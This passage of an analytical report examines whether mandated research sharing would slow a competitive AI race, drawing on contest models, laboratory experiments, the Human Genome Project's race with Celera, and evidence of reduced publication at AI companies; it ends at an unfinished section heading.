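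A government can't infer from voluntary releases that sharing is calming the race, because in this model a developer opens its work only to improve its competitive position. Research effort is fixed, so openness speeds up the developers who benefit without slowing any others. Mladenovic and colleagues treat total scientific progress as the social goal, while a government worried about haste might want less progress. The model is more useful for predicting who would resist a sharing rule. A subsidy or legal exemption of a given size would tend to persuade laggards first, even though sharing the leaders' research would reduce decisiveness most.

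### Free-riding on other labs' research

A lab that receives its rivals' findings has less reason to do its own research. Economists usually consider this free-riding a problem, but a government that wanted less capability research would welcome it.

The effect of sharing research on progress depends on what competitors are trying to gain. *Research among Copycats* (Smrkolj and Wagener, 2014) reviews models of firms that do research to lower their production costs. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model, each firm does less research as more of its results are shared, but technology still improves until half are shared, because each firm gets more from the other. In a 1992 model by Kamien and colleagues, firms benefit from each other's research effort instead of its results, and more sharing makes technology worse no matter how much is already shared. In both models, lower costs are valuable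 even to a firm that doesn't overtake its rival. If AI companies do research mainly to make their products cheaper, and sharing works as in the 1988 model, a moderate sharing rule could speed up progress.

Free-riding can also protect a leader. In Smrkolj and Wagener's model, two firms adjust their research over time. A leader with low costs gains little from further research, while the laggard gains more from copying it, so the leader may invest very little. The laggard then has little to copy and finds it harder to catch up.

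Gan rules out free-riding by assuming that labs give up nothing extra when they contribute to the shared frontier. The theorem therefore determines the labs' average research but not how they divide the work. If labs did have to give something up to contribute, each would prefer that the others do it, and the industry would move even more slowly than the labs would jointly choose.

### Sharing that closes the gap

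Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it would bring more developers close to the front and tighten the final stage of the race. Suppose an AI system needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead could pause to do that work, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by pausing. A close race also discourages safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes a system run a hundred times slower.

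The strength of this objection depends partly on whether the sharing rule covers old research as well as new. Suppose one lab in the earlier logistic example has a head start. Both labs still do the same amount of research, because an extra unit of research raises each lab's chance of winning by the same amount. Sharing half of all new research halves their effort. But if the labs also share half of the research behind the head start, the gap narrows and the lab that is behind has more reason to compete.

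| Leader's head start | Research per lab, no sharing | Half of new research shared | Half of old and new research shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

With a head start of 100, sharing half of everything raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2 to 12 percent and triples both labs' effort. Effort falls below its original level only if the fraction shared, β, exceeds about 0.93. As in the Tullock contest, a small step toward this kind of sharing raises effort when the laggard's chance of winning is below about 18 percent. A government could avoid this increase by requiring labs to share only new findings, though new papers and models often reveal older methods.

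Sharing research can raise the risk of disaster even if it also makes the contest less decisive. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states with a capability gap of 1 face a 9 percent risk of disaster when decisiveness is high (m = 10). If sharing closed the gap and halved decisiveness, the risk would rise to 56 percent. To bring the risk back to 9 percent with the gap closed, decisiveness would have to fall by about three quarters from its starting level.

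*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some reason to hope that a laggard would make fewer unsafe choices as the gap closed. But in its experiment, an opponent's unsafe choice predicted a player's next unsafe choice more consistently than the player's position did, so two close rivals could still provoke each other into unsafe choices.

Gan and Bostrom reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the least careful developer. With immediate and complete sharing, a lab that pauses doesn't fall behind, because it still receives whatever its rivals discover. This weakens Bostrom's worry about losing the lead. But Bostrom expects a large enough group of competitors to include at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards. In Gan's model, all labs lose their future profits in a catastrophe and respond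 to that risk in the same way, so none is reckless. If one were, sharing would give it the other labs' discoveries without making it more careful.

### Sharing safety findings but not capability findings

Labs could instead share only what they learn about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that such cooperation could make the race less intense, and Bostrom also thinks openness about safety measures is probably beneficial. Sharing safety findings doesn't help a careless developer build a more powerful system, at least if the findings are useful only for safety.

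Sharing a safety finding that doesn't affect performance leaves each lab's lead unchanged, so it doesn't make the race less decisive. Each lab still gains as much from being faster, and may speed up because the danger is lower. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their original speed. But racing labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

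Free-riding on safety research is harmful. If safety research has diminishing returns, the findings a lab gets from its rivals reduce the value of doing more of its own, so a government might want to combine sharing with a minimum level of safety research at each lab. It would also have to decide which findings count as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

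*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how the price of computing power affects safety. It finds that the effect of cheaper computing power depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power increases. The paper leaves open when sharing insights that make research more productive would improve safety. Developers might use the effort they save for more safety work or for more speed.

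## Laboratory experiments on decisiveness and effort

The theory assumes that competitors work out and choose their most profitable effort. Economists have tested this by having people play contests for money. Each player receives a sum, decides how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize, and keeps the rest. Spending is the player's effort, and the experimenter sets the decisiveness, r. Sheremeta (2013) notes in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that contestants' actual effort is difficult to measure outside the laboratory.

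Millner and Pratt ran the first of these experiments in 1989, using r = 1 and r = 3. Pairs of players competed for $8. At r = 1 each player should spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more. The results at r = 3 are harder to interpret. *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998) points out that Millner and Pratt compared them with the wrong prediction. The simple formula gives $6 per player, but it doesn't hold above r = 2. At r = 3 players should spend $4 on average. Players could also keep adding to their spending for 90 seconds while watching what their rival spent, whereas the theory assumes that both choose once, at the same time.

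Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, gave players a table of the expected earnings from every pair of choices. Spending at r = 1 then matched the prediction. But only ten pairs took part, and each player faced the same opponent throughout, which makes it easier for both to limit their spending.

### The lottery against the all-pay auction

Potters and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. In 1996, they had 116 students at the University of Amsterdam play either a lottery with r = 1 or an all-pay auction. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the students at random, gave each player 15 points and offered a prize of 13. Players also had a table of expected earnings.

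| Contest | Predicted total effort | Observed, all rounds | Observed, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (r = 1) | 6 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| All-pay auction | 12 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

Over the whole experiment, total effort was 15 percent lower in the lottery, the less decisive contest, far short of the predicted 50 percent. The difference between the contests grew with practice, from 11 percent in the first twenty rounds to 23 percent in the last ten.

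The experiment had only nine sessions, five with the lottery and four with the auction, so the statistical evidence is modest. The difference in effort is significant at the 5 percent level in the last ten rounds but not over all thirty. In one lottery session, pairs spent 12.8 points on average, more than pairs spent in three of the four auction sessions.

In another 1998 experiment, Davis and Reilly compared the same two contests with four players in each. The all-pay auction again drew more effort, though players in both contests spent much more than predicted. Citing these two experiments and three others, Sheremeta (2018) concludes in *Experimental Research on Contests* that effort falls when luck matters more. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, at least between equally matched players, but its size is much less certain. A government that relied on the theoretical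 figure could greatly overestimate the slowdown.

### Why players spend too much

Excess effort is one of the most common findings in this field. Sheremeta reviewed 30 experiments with equal players and r = 1, and 28 of them found significantly more effort than predicted. The median excess was 72 percent. In some experiments players spent so much that they lost money on average.

Potters and colleagues attribute the excess spending to mistakes. In their lottery, each player should spend 3 points but can spend anything from 0 to 15, so a confused player who picks a number at random will probably spend too much. In the all-pay auction, the predicted choices are spread evenly from 0 to 12, with an average of 6, so random choices barely change the average.

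Sheremeta tested this idea in 2011 by varying how much players could spend. Four players competed for a prize of 120, and in equilibrium each would spend 22.5. Those who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a limit of 40 spent 21.0. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The result fits the mistakes explanation, although people with more money may simply be more willing to spend it. A small budget might also explain why Shogren and Baik found no overspending, since their players could spend at most 24 on a prize of 32.

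The excess may rise and then fall as players' budgets grow relative to the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports that a later analysis of the 30 experiments found this inverted U. The excess also rises with the number of contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine.

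Some people also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of a contest for 120 points, Sheremeta asked players how much they would spend to win a prize of zero. More than 40 percent spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds. Other proposed causes include impulsiveness and a wish to earn more than one's rival.

The effect of lowering decisiveness depends on why players overspend. Enjoyment of winning acts like a larger prize, so it raises effort at every level of r, but cutting r from 2 to 1 would still halve effort between equals. A player who chooses at random doesn't respond to r at all, so mistakes weaken the effect of the policy. The Amsterdam results fit mistakes better, because players who enjoyed winning should also have overspent in the all-pay auction, and on average players did not.

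Excess effort also depends on the type of contest. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) covers a third type, the rank-order tournament, in which luck is added to each player's effort and the highest total wins. Average effort in these tournaments is usually close to the prediction, according to Sheremeta. The logistic contest in the AI models also adds luck to effort, so the 72 percent figure may not apply to it.

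### Unequal players

Players compete less when one of them has an advantage. Fonseca (2009), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, had pairs compete for a prize of 200 at r = 1. In some sessions the players were equal, and in others each unit the stronger player spent counted as 7 lottery balls and each unit the weaker player spent counted as 3. Both players valued the prize equally and paid the same for each unit, so theory predicts that unequal players would spend the same amount as each other, but less than equal players would.

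| Player | Predicted effort | Observed, last ten of 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal players | 50 | 85 |
| Stronger player | 42 | 62 |
| Weaker player | 42 | 61 |

The discouragement effect of inequality was stronger than predicted. It lowered total effort by 28 percent rather than 16 percent, even though everyone still spent too much.

The weaker players reacted very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. In the last ten rounds, about a third of their choices were 20 or less, close to giving up, while 15 percent were above 140. In *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry*, Riyanto, Yang and Zhu found that the weakest contestants in their experiment took part more often than predicted. A government therefore could not count on every competitor that is far behind to drop out of a race.

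Fonseca also ran sessions in which the stronger player moved first and the weaker one responded after seeing that choice. In theory, the stronger player should spend 86 and the weaker one nothing. In about four in ten cases, the stronger player spent between 60 and 100 and the weaker one spent little or nothing. But many weaker players responded with very large sums and lost money on average. Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista likewise found in *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information* that players who moved in turn followed simple rules of thumb more closely than they followed the theory.

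These experiments don't directly test whether lowering decisiveness can raise effort between very unequal rivals. Fonseca kept r at 1 throughout. Theory predicts that lowering it would have reduced effort, because the weaker player had a 30 percent chance of winning when both spent the same, and lowering r raises effort only when that chance is below 18 percent. Davis and Reilly came closer by adding a player with a higher valuation to both the lottery and the all-pay auction, but their finding that the auction drew more effort comes from the contests without that player. A direct test would need a larger gap between rivals, such as ten to one, and several values of r.

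### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, concerns safety rather than spending. The experiment recruited people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them, 44 percent from South Africa. Each played the part of a company racing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

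Unsafe choices put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always chosen unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had done so half the time had half that chance. Losers faced no such risk, and one player's setback never hurt the other, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster hurts other players too.

| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices after the first round |
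|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

The researchers had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no difference. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the ones they found are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

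The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The effect of falling behind is less certain. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and 21 percent lower odds in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. Because players get ahead by choosing unsafe, it is hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits.

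The experimenters varied only risk, and positions changed as people played. Decisiveness was extreme in every group because a half-step lead won the whole prize. If both players always chose safe in a nine-round race, each would earn 59 units. If one switched to unsafe just once, that player would win, and their expected earnings would rise to about 99 even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. If a half-step lead gave only a 55 percent chance of the prize, the same switch would bring almost no gain. An experiment that varied how much a lead improves the chance of winning would test the proposal to lower decisiveness much more directly.

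### From students to companies

Laboratory experiments are good at showing the direction in which people respond, because the experimenter can change one rule at a time. They also reveal regular departures from the theory, such as excess effort. But they don't show how strongly an AI company or a government would respond, because the stakes are small. The students in Amsterdam earned about $15 each, and the AI race experiment paid a bonus of at most £5.

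Companies have more at stake and can pay analysts to work out a strategy, so they may make fewer mistakes than students. If so, lowering decisiveness could reduce their effort by more than it did in Amsterdam. But the students could practice for 30 rounds. Fonseca's equal players spent 119.5 each in the first ten rounds, so together they spent more than the prize was worth, and they cut this to 85 each in the last ten. Companies can't repeat a race, so the early rounds may be a better guide to how they would behave.

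Companies and states act as groups, and Sheremeta reports even more excess effort in contests between groups than between individuals. One explanation is hostility toward outsiders. The extra effort may not carry over to companies, because each group member in those experiments usually decides separately how much to contribute, whereas a company's managers can set its budget centrally.

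## Historical case: the Human Genome Project's daily data release and the race with Celera

Players in laboratory races compete for a few pounds, but in the late 1990s two large organizations raced to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project, funded mainly by the US government and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, tried to put its new data online every day. Its rival, the company Celera Genomics, could use all of those data without having to share its own. The race sped up. This is the closest historical case to a test of what happens when one rival shares its results.

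The project began in 1990 and aimed by 2005 to read the sequence of human DNA, which has about three billion chemical units called bases. Its planners expected to spend about $200 million a year.

### The rule the laboratories agreed in Bermuda

Geneticists normally released their data when they published an article. From 1992 the project's American funders required release within six months. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda and agreed that large laboratories would put every assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 bases online automatically, preferably every day, even though these stretches still contained errors. Finished sequence would go to the public databases immediately. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces these rules, known as the Bermuda Principles, to the biologists John Sulston and Robert Waterston,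 who had shared data in much the same way while sequencing the genome of a worm.

Much of the discussion in Bermuda was about coordination. The laboratories still had 99 percent of the genome to sequence, and they were less likely to sequence the same stretch twice if they could see each other's progress. From 1997, a laboratory could reserve new regions totaling at most about three times the amount of sequence it had released the year before.

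Daily release was also a defense against patents. Companies had begun to seek patents on gene fragments whose function they didn't know, but nobody could claim a sequence as new once it was public. Participants at the meeting also wanted to keep the largest laboratories from exploiting the data before anyone else saw them. Morgan (2011), who organized the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, writes in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* that the principles eased the impression that a few heavily funded researchers would have an unprecedented advantage over other scientists.

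The geneticist Maynard Olson favored open data but boycotted the meeting because he thought a laboratory needed more than a day to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who later helped found Celera, argued in the journal *Science* that nightly release might suit some laboratories but that the project shouldn't impose it on all of them.

The principles had little legal force, so compliance depended on funding and peer pressure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 percent of the project's human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. American law allowed grantees to patent their inventions, so the NIH could only monitor and discourage patents on raw sequence.

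Other countries were expected to follow the daily release policy. Germany had promised a group of drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access to its laboratories' data, after up to six months of confidentiality. In March 1997 American officials warned the German research ministry that a program with such restrictions was not really part of the project. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories. Japan received a similar warning by letter in 1998, because a government agency there was holding back completed sequences for months.

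Even so, laboratories often fell short of the goal of daily release. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre in England, the world's largest sequencing laboratory, was releasing its unfinished data weekly. In 1997 some laboratories released data only every three months.

Inside the project, sharing was mutual, and it seems to have weakened one kind of race without slowing the work. Scientists hunting for disease genes in the 1980s and early 1990s had often hidden their data from competitors. Under the Bermuda Principles, a laboratory that found a valuable gene had to release it and keep sequencing. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, recalled years later that this kept people disciplined. In the logistic example, by contrast, complete sharing stops research because the labs work only for the chance of winning. Sharing slows research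 only if it removes the reward researchers are working for, and the genome laboratories kept going because their funders paid them to produce sequence.

### Celera's plan and the project's response

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years, finishing four years ahead of the Human Genome Project and at a much lower cost. His partners included the head of Applied Biosystems, which made the leading sequencing machines. Celera planned to sell access to its database, patent a limited number of genes and release its data every three months. The project's scientists objected that this fell short of the Bermuda Principles. Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never," according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023).

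Some critics now called for ending the project's federal funding. Venter suggested that the project leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse instead. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, the project's American leader, Francis Collins, replied that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that its shareholders might change their minds. Celera never released its data quarterly, but according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the contrast between its plan for quarterly release and the project's daily release helped persuade Congress that both efforts should continue.

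Venter's offer resembled the pact in Stafford and Trager's model, which holds only if the side that stops its research can resume the race. The Human Genome Project would have found it difficult to resume after dismantling its human sequencing program, and Celera, as a leader that intended to sell its discoveries, had an obvious reason to break its word.

The project sped up instead. It moved its target date for a complete sequence from 2005 to 2003 and added a rougher working draft, planned for 2001 and then moved up to 2000. The Wellcome Trust committed more money. In 1999 the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centers, which used the same new Applied Biosystems machines as Celera. By the project's own account, its coverage of the genome then rose from about 10 percent to more than 90 percent in roughly 15 months.

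On June 26, 2000, the two sides announced a tie at the White House, after a US official had negotiated a truce. They published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the project carried on and declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

The project gave up some quality for speed, at least for a time. Before Celera entered the race, it had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence, but the draft had many gaps and covered only about 94 percent of the genome. Putting off the difficult parts is a mild version of giving up safety in an AI race, because the genome laboratories could fill the gaps later, whereas an AI developer might not get a chance to repair the damage from an accident.

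### How much Celera relied on the public data

Sequencing machines can read only short pieces of DNA. Scientists therefore read many overlapping pieces, and software joins them together. The project first divided the genome into long fragments whose positions it knew, then sequenced each fragment separately. Celera skipped this mapping step, broke up the whole genome at once and relied on software to put the pieces in order.

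Celera also used the project's data. Celera's 2001 paper, *The sequence of the human genome*, reports that the company generated enough sequence in nine months to read each base 5.11 times on average. Celera then cut the public sequence into 550-base pieces, which added another 2.9-fold coverage. Venter's 1998 forecast had assumed 10-fold coverage, so the public data may have let Celera stop after about half the sequencing it had planned.

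In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston, leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had relied on the project's data much more than the figure of 2.9 suggested. They said Celera had cut the public sequence into evenly spaced pieces, each overlapping the next by half its length, which software could easily rejoin. When they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way, their software rebuilt it with half the sequence in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random pieces at 5-fold coverage, close to what Celera had produced itself, the figure was only 11,000. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* likewise objected that the evenly spaced pieces reflected the full 7.5-fold coverage in the public data.

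Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied within weeks in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They pointed out that they had started from 677,708 public fragments in no particular order, not from the project's assembled genome. Chromosome 22 makes up only about 1 percent of the genome, and its finished sequence was much cleaner than most of the public data. When they repeated the test with all the public data and allowed for errors in the overlaps, half the sequence lay in stretches shorter than 6,800 bases. They credited the order of the final sequence to Celera's 27 million paired reads, which link nearby parts of the genome.

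The reply weakens the claim that the public assembly survived intact, but it doesn't show that Celera's result was independent of the public project. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of Celera's two assemblies was a completely pure application of its method. Waterston and colleagues noted that all the biological findings in Celera's paper came from the assembly that relied explicitly on the public project's maps.

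Celera could eventually do without most of the public data. In 2001 it used improved software to assemble the mouse genome from its own data alone, and the result was good enough to prompt a new attempt at the human genome. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004) describes a human sequence based only on Celera's data and on short sequences from the ends of long DNA fragments. Waterston told Genome Biology (2004) that it would be good to have a second human sequence to compare with the first.

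The new assembly came three years after the race and used better software, so it doesn't show that Celera could have published in February 2001 without the public data. Those data probably saved Celera time and money, even if it could eventually have produced them itself. Waterston, Lander and Sulston took this as an argument for sharing and ended their paper, "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer." A government that wanted to slow a race would see the same evidence as a warning against sharing.

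### What exclusive access was worth

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera controlled access to the 1,682 genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. These made up about 6 percent of all known human genes. Academics could use the data without charge for noncommercial research, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a license.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured how these restrictions affected later research. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

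These differences could instead have arisen because public laboratories deliberately sequenced some medically promising genes early, which may have left Celera with less interesting ones. Williams therefore also followed individual Celera genes over time. The project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003, which ended Celera's control. The number of papers on a gene rose in the first year after it became public. This comparison is fairer because how much scientists had studied a gene before 2001 did not predict in which of those years it became public. From all her tests, Williams concludes that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

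The result is specific to Celera's contractual terms of access, and gene patents may work differently. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research and investment.

More follow-on research is usually good. But if the same pattern held in AI, a rule that opened one company's findings to others could speed up everyone who builds on them. That would undo some of the slowdown that governments hoped to get by making the race less decisive.

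Celera's sales also showed how valuable a temporary lead can be. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for its data, although they knew the same sequences would be free by 2003. A policy of eventual release would not remove this part of the reward for being first.

### What one-way release does to the incentive to race

When two labs share equally, each gains less from its own research. If only one lab shares, the other keeps its full incentive. Suppose the first lab does x units of research and passes a fraction β to the second, which does y units and shares nothing. The first lab's lead is then

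x − (y + βx) = (1 − β)x − y

An extra unit of research by the first lab adds only 1 − β to its lead, but an extra unit by the second lab reduces that lead by a full unit. The table applies this to the earlier logistic example with two equal labs.

| Who shares half of their research | First lab's research | Second lab's research | Second lab's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 10 | 10 | 10 |
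| Both labs | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Only the first lab | 4.9 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Only the first lab, and the second lab's prize halves | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

With one-way sharing, the second lab works almost as hard as before and also gets the first lab's findings, so it reaches a higher capability than either lab would have without sharing. A one-way rule could therefore speed up the most advanced developer even as total research fell. This result depends heavily on the prize. In the last row, where the release also halves what winning is worth to the second lab, its capability falls to 7.5, the same as when both labs share.

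The project's data release shrank Celera's prize, which is different from making the contest less decisive. Celera could sell exclusive access only to sequences that were not yet public. Under its original plan, it would have had a head start of about four years, from 2001 to 2005. The project cut this to two years by moving its own completion date to 2003, and because of daily release, most genes were already public when Celera published. Any effect on Celera's behavior therefore combines a smaller prize with a less decisive race, and we cannot tell from this history how much each contributed.

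Celera entered the race despite the prospect of a smaller prize. The Bermuda Principles were two years old when it launched, and its founders knew them well, since Venter and Adams had publicly opposed them. The founders evidently expected a few years' lead and some patents to be worth the investment.

The model predicts that a lab whose findings go to its rival will cut its research by half, but the project itself worked faster. The model assumes that a lab wants to be ahead, and the project's leaders mainly wanted the genome to be public. Williams describes the aim of the working draft as getting most of the genome into the public domain as soon as possible. Celera could not sell any stretch that the project released first, so the project competed by giving data away, and it had to be quick to succeed. An AI developer that published its models to keep a competitor from dominating the market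 might hurry for the same reason.

Releasing the data also narrowed the gap between the rivals. Celera entered eight years after the project began and could immediately use the project's old and new maps and sequences. In the logistic example, sharing half of both old and new research triples effort when the leader starts very far ahead. The genome race fits that pattern, but Celera's method and machines also helped it catch up, and nobody can say how far behind it would have been without the public data.

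### Whether the project would have sped up anyway

The timing suggests that Celera caused the acceleration. Within a year of Celera's announcement, the project had a new completion date and a plan for a draft, and it was concentrating its sequencing in a few large centers. It also faced a threat to its funding. Williams notes that many observers attribute the scale-up to Celera's entry, though her study does not test whether Celera sped up sequencing.

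But the project had been planning to speed up before Celera existed. In the mid-1990s Sulston and Waterston already thought they could beat the 2005 deadline by gradually improving existing methods. In 1996 the NIH began funding trials of large-scale human sequencing for two years, with a possible third, so a decision on expansion was due around 1998 or 1999 anyway. The new machines would also have sped up sequencing whoever bought them.

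These earlier plans were modest compared with what followed. In 1996 the Sanger Centre, the world's largest sequencing laboratory, hoped to increase its output from 20 million to 100 million bases a year within three years. Even at the higher rate, it would have finished only about 3 percent of the genome each year. This target was for finished sequence, which takes more work than a draft, so it understates how fast a draft might have appeared. Still, the project would probably have sped up without Celera, but by less, and it probably would not have switched to a draft so soon.

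The effect of the new machines is harder to separate from that of the competition, because the machines arrived at the same time as Celera and the head of the company that made them was one of Celera's founders. A comparable genome project with the same machines and no competitor would help separate the two, but there was only one race for the human genome.

Neither account isolates the effect of daily release. If the project had kept its data private, Celera would have had to do more sequencing itself and might have finished later. But it could have sold exclusive access to far more than 6 percent of the genes, and that larger prize would have given it more reason to hurry. Congress might also have cut the public project's funding if its leaders could not have pointed to daily release, which would have left Celera with much less competition. These effects do not all work in the same direction,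 and we cannot tell from one race which was largest.

The genome race also carried no risk of a shared catastrophe for Celera and the project. In Gan's model of sharing, fear of such a catastrophe is part of the reason labs slow down.

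## Observed conduct: secrecy and reduced publication at AI companies

Celera kept its sequences private to sell access to them, and AI companies have similar reasons to keep their methods private. A finding that rivals never see adds its full value to a lab's lead, so companies can make a race more decisive by publishing less. In the logistic contest, if the fraction of research that reaches rivals fell from a half to a quarter, decisiveness would rise by 50 percent. Nobody has measured this fraction for AI. Outsiders can observe only what companies disclose, and the leading companies disclose much less about how they build their models than they did a decade ago.

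### From open publication to GPT-4

When Bostrom analyzed openness in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. OpenAI, then a new organization, had made openness part of its brand. Openness was in the companies' own interest, since talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish.

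OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, the dataset construction and the training method. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

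Google moved in the same direction more gradually. Its researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, but the company was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. Around the start of April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the aim was to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

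ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely, including papers with sensitive information about the company's Gemini models. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that the policy had changed, beginning with its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other AI lab. That acknowledgment makes the story more credible than anonymous testimony alone would, but it doesn't show how many papers the rules stopped or how useful those papers would have been to a competitor.

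### Measuring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and their practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

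Part of this drop comes from changes in the index. In 2025 the researchers introduced 55 new indicators, made some of the old ones stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also scored several companies for the first time. Only seven companies prepared their own transparency reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

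The index also covers much that would be of no use to a competitor, such as water consumption and whistleblower protection, so a falling average is a poor measure of how far the spillover rate has fallen. About a third of the indicators concern the resources and methods that go into a model. These include training data and computing power, which are among the subjects companies disclose least about, so the secrecy does extend to information rivals would want.

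Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training, so companies hide their methods better than the scale of their efforts. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and four came with open-source training code.

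### Hidden reasoning and restricted models

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and competitors could study this text or train their own models on it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) added an indicator for whether users can see a model's intermediate reasoning. A company can hide this reasoning only if it keeps the model on its own servers, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can read everything it writes.

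A company can also keep a whole model from the public. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone but limited the related Mythos 5 to trusted partners, Sherwood News reported. Anthropic had warned a month earlier that Mythos had rapidly found thousands of software vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Days after the release, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic temporarily turned off both models for all users.

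Anthropic was open about what Mythos could do but restricted who could use it. Such a restriction keeps most rivals from studying the model's answers, though it also reduces the company's sales. How the restriction affects Anthropic's lead depends partly on how much the company gains from using the model in its own research.

### What still spreads

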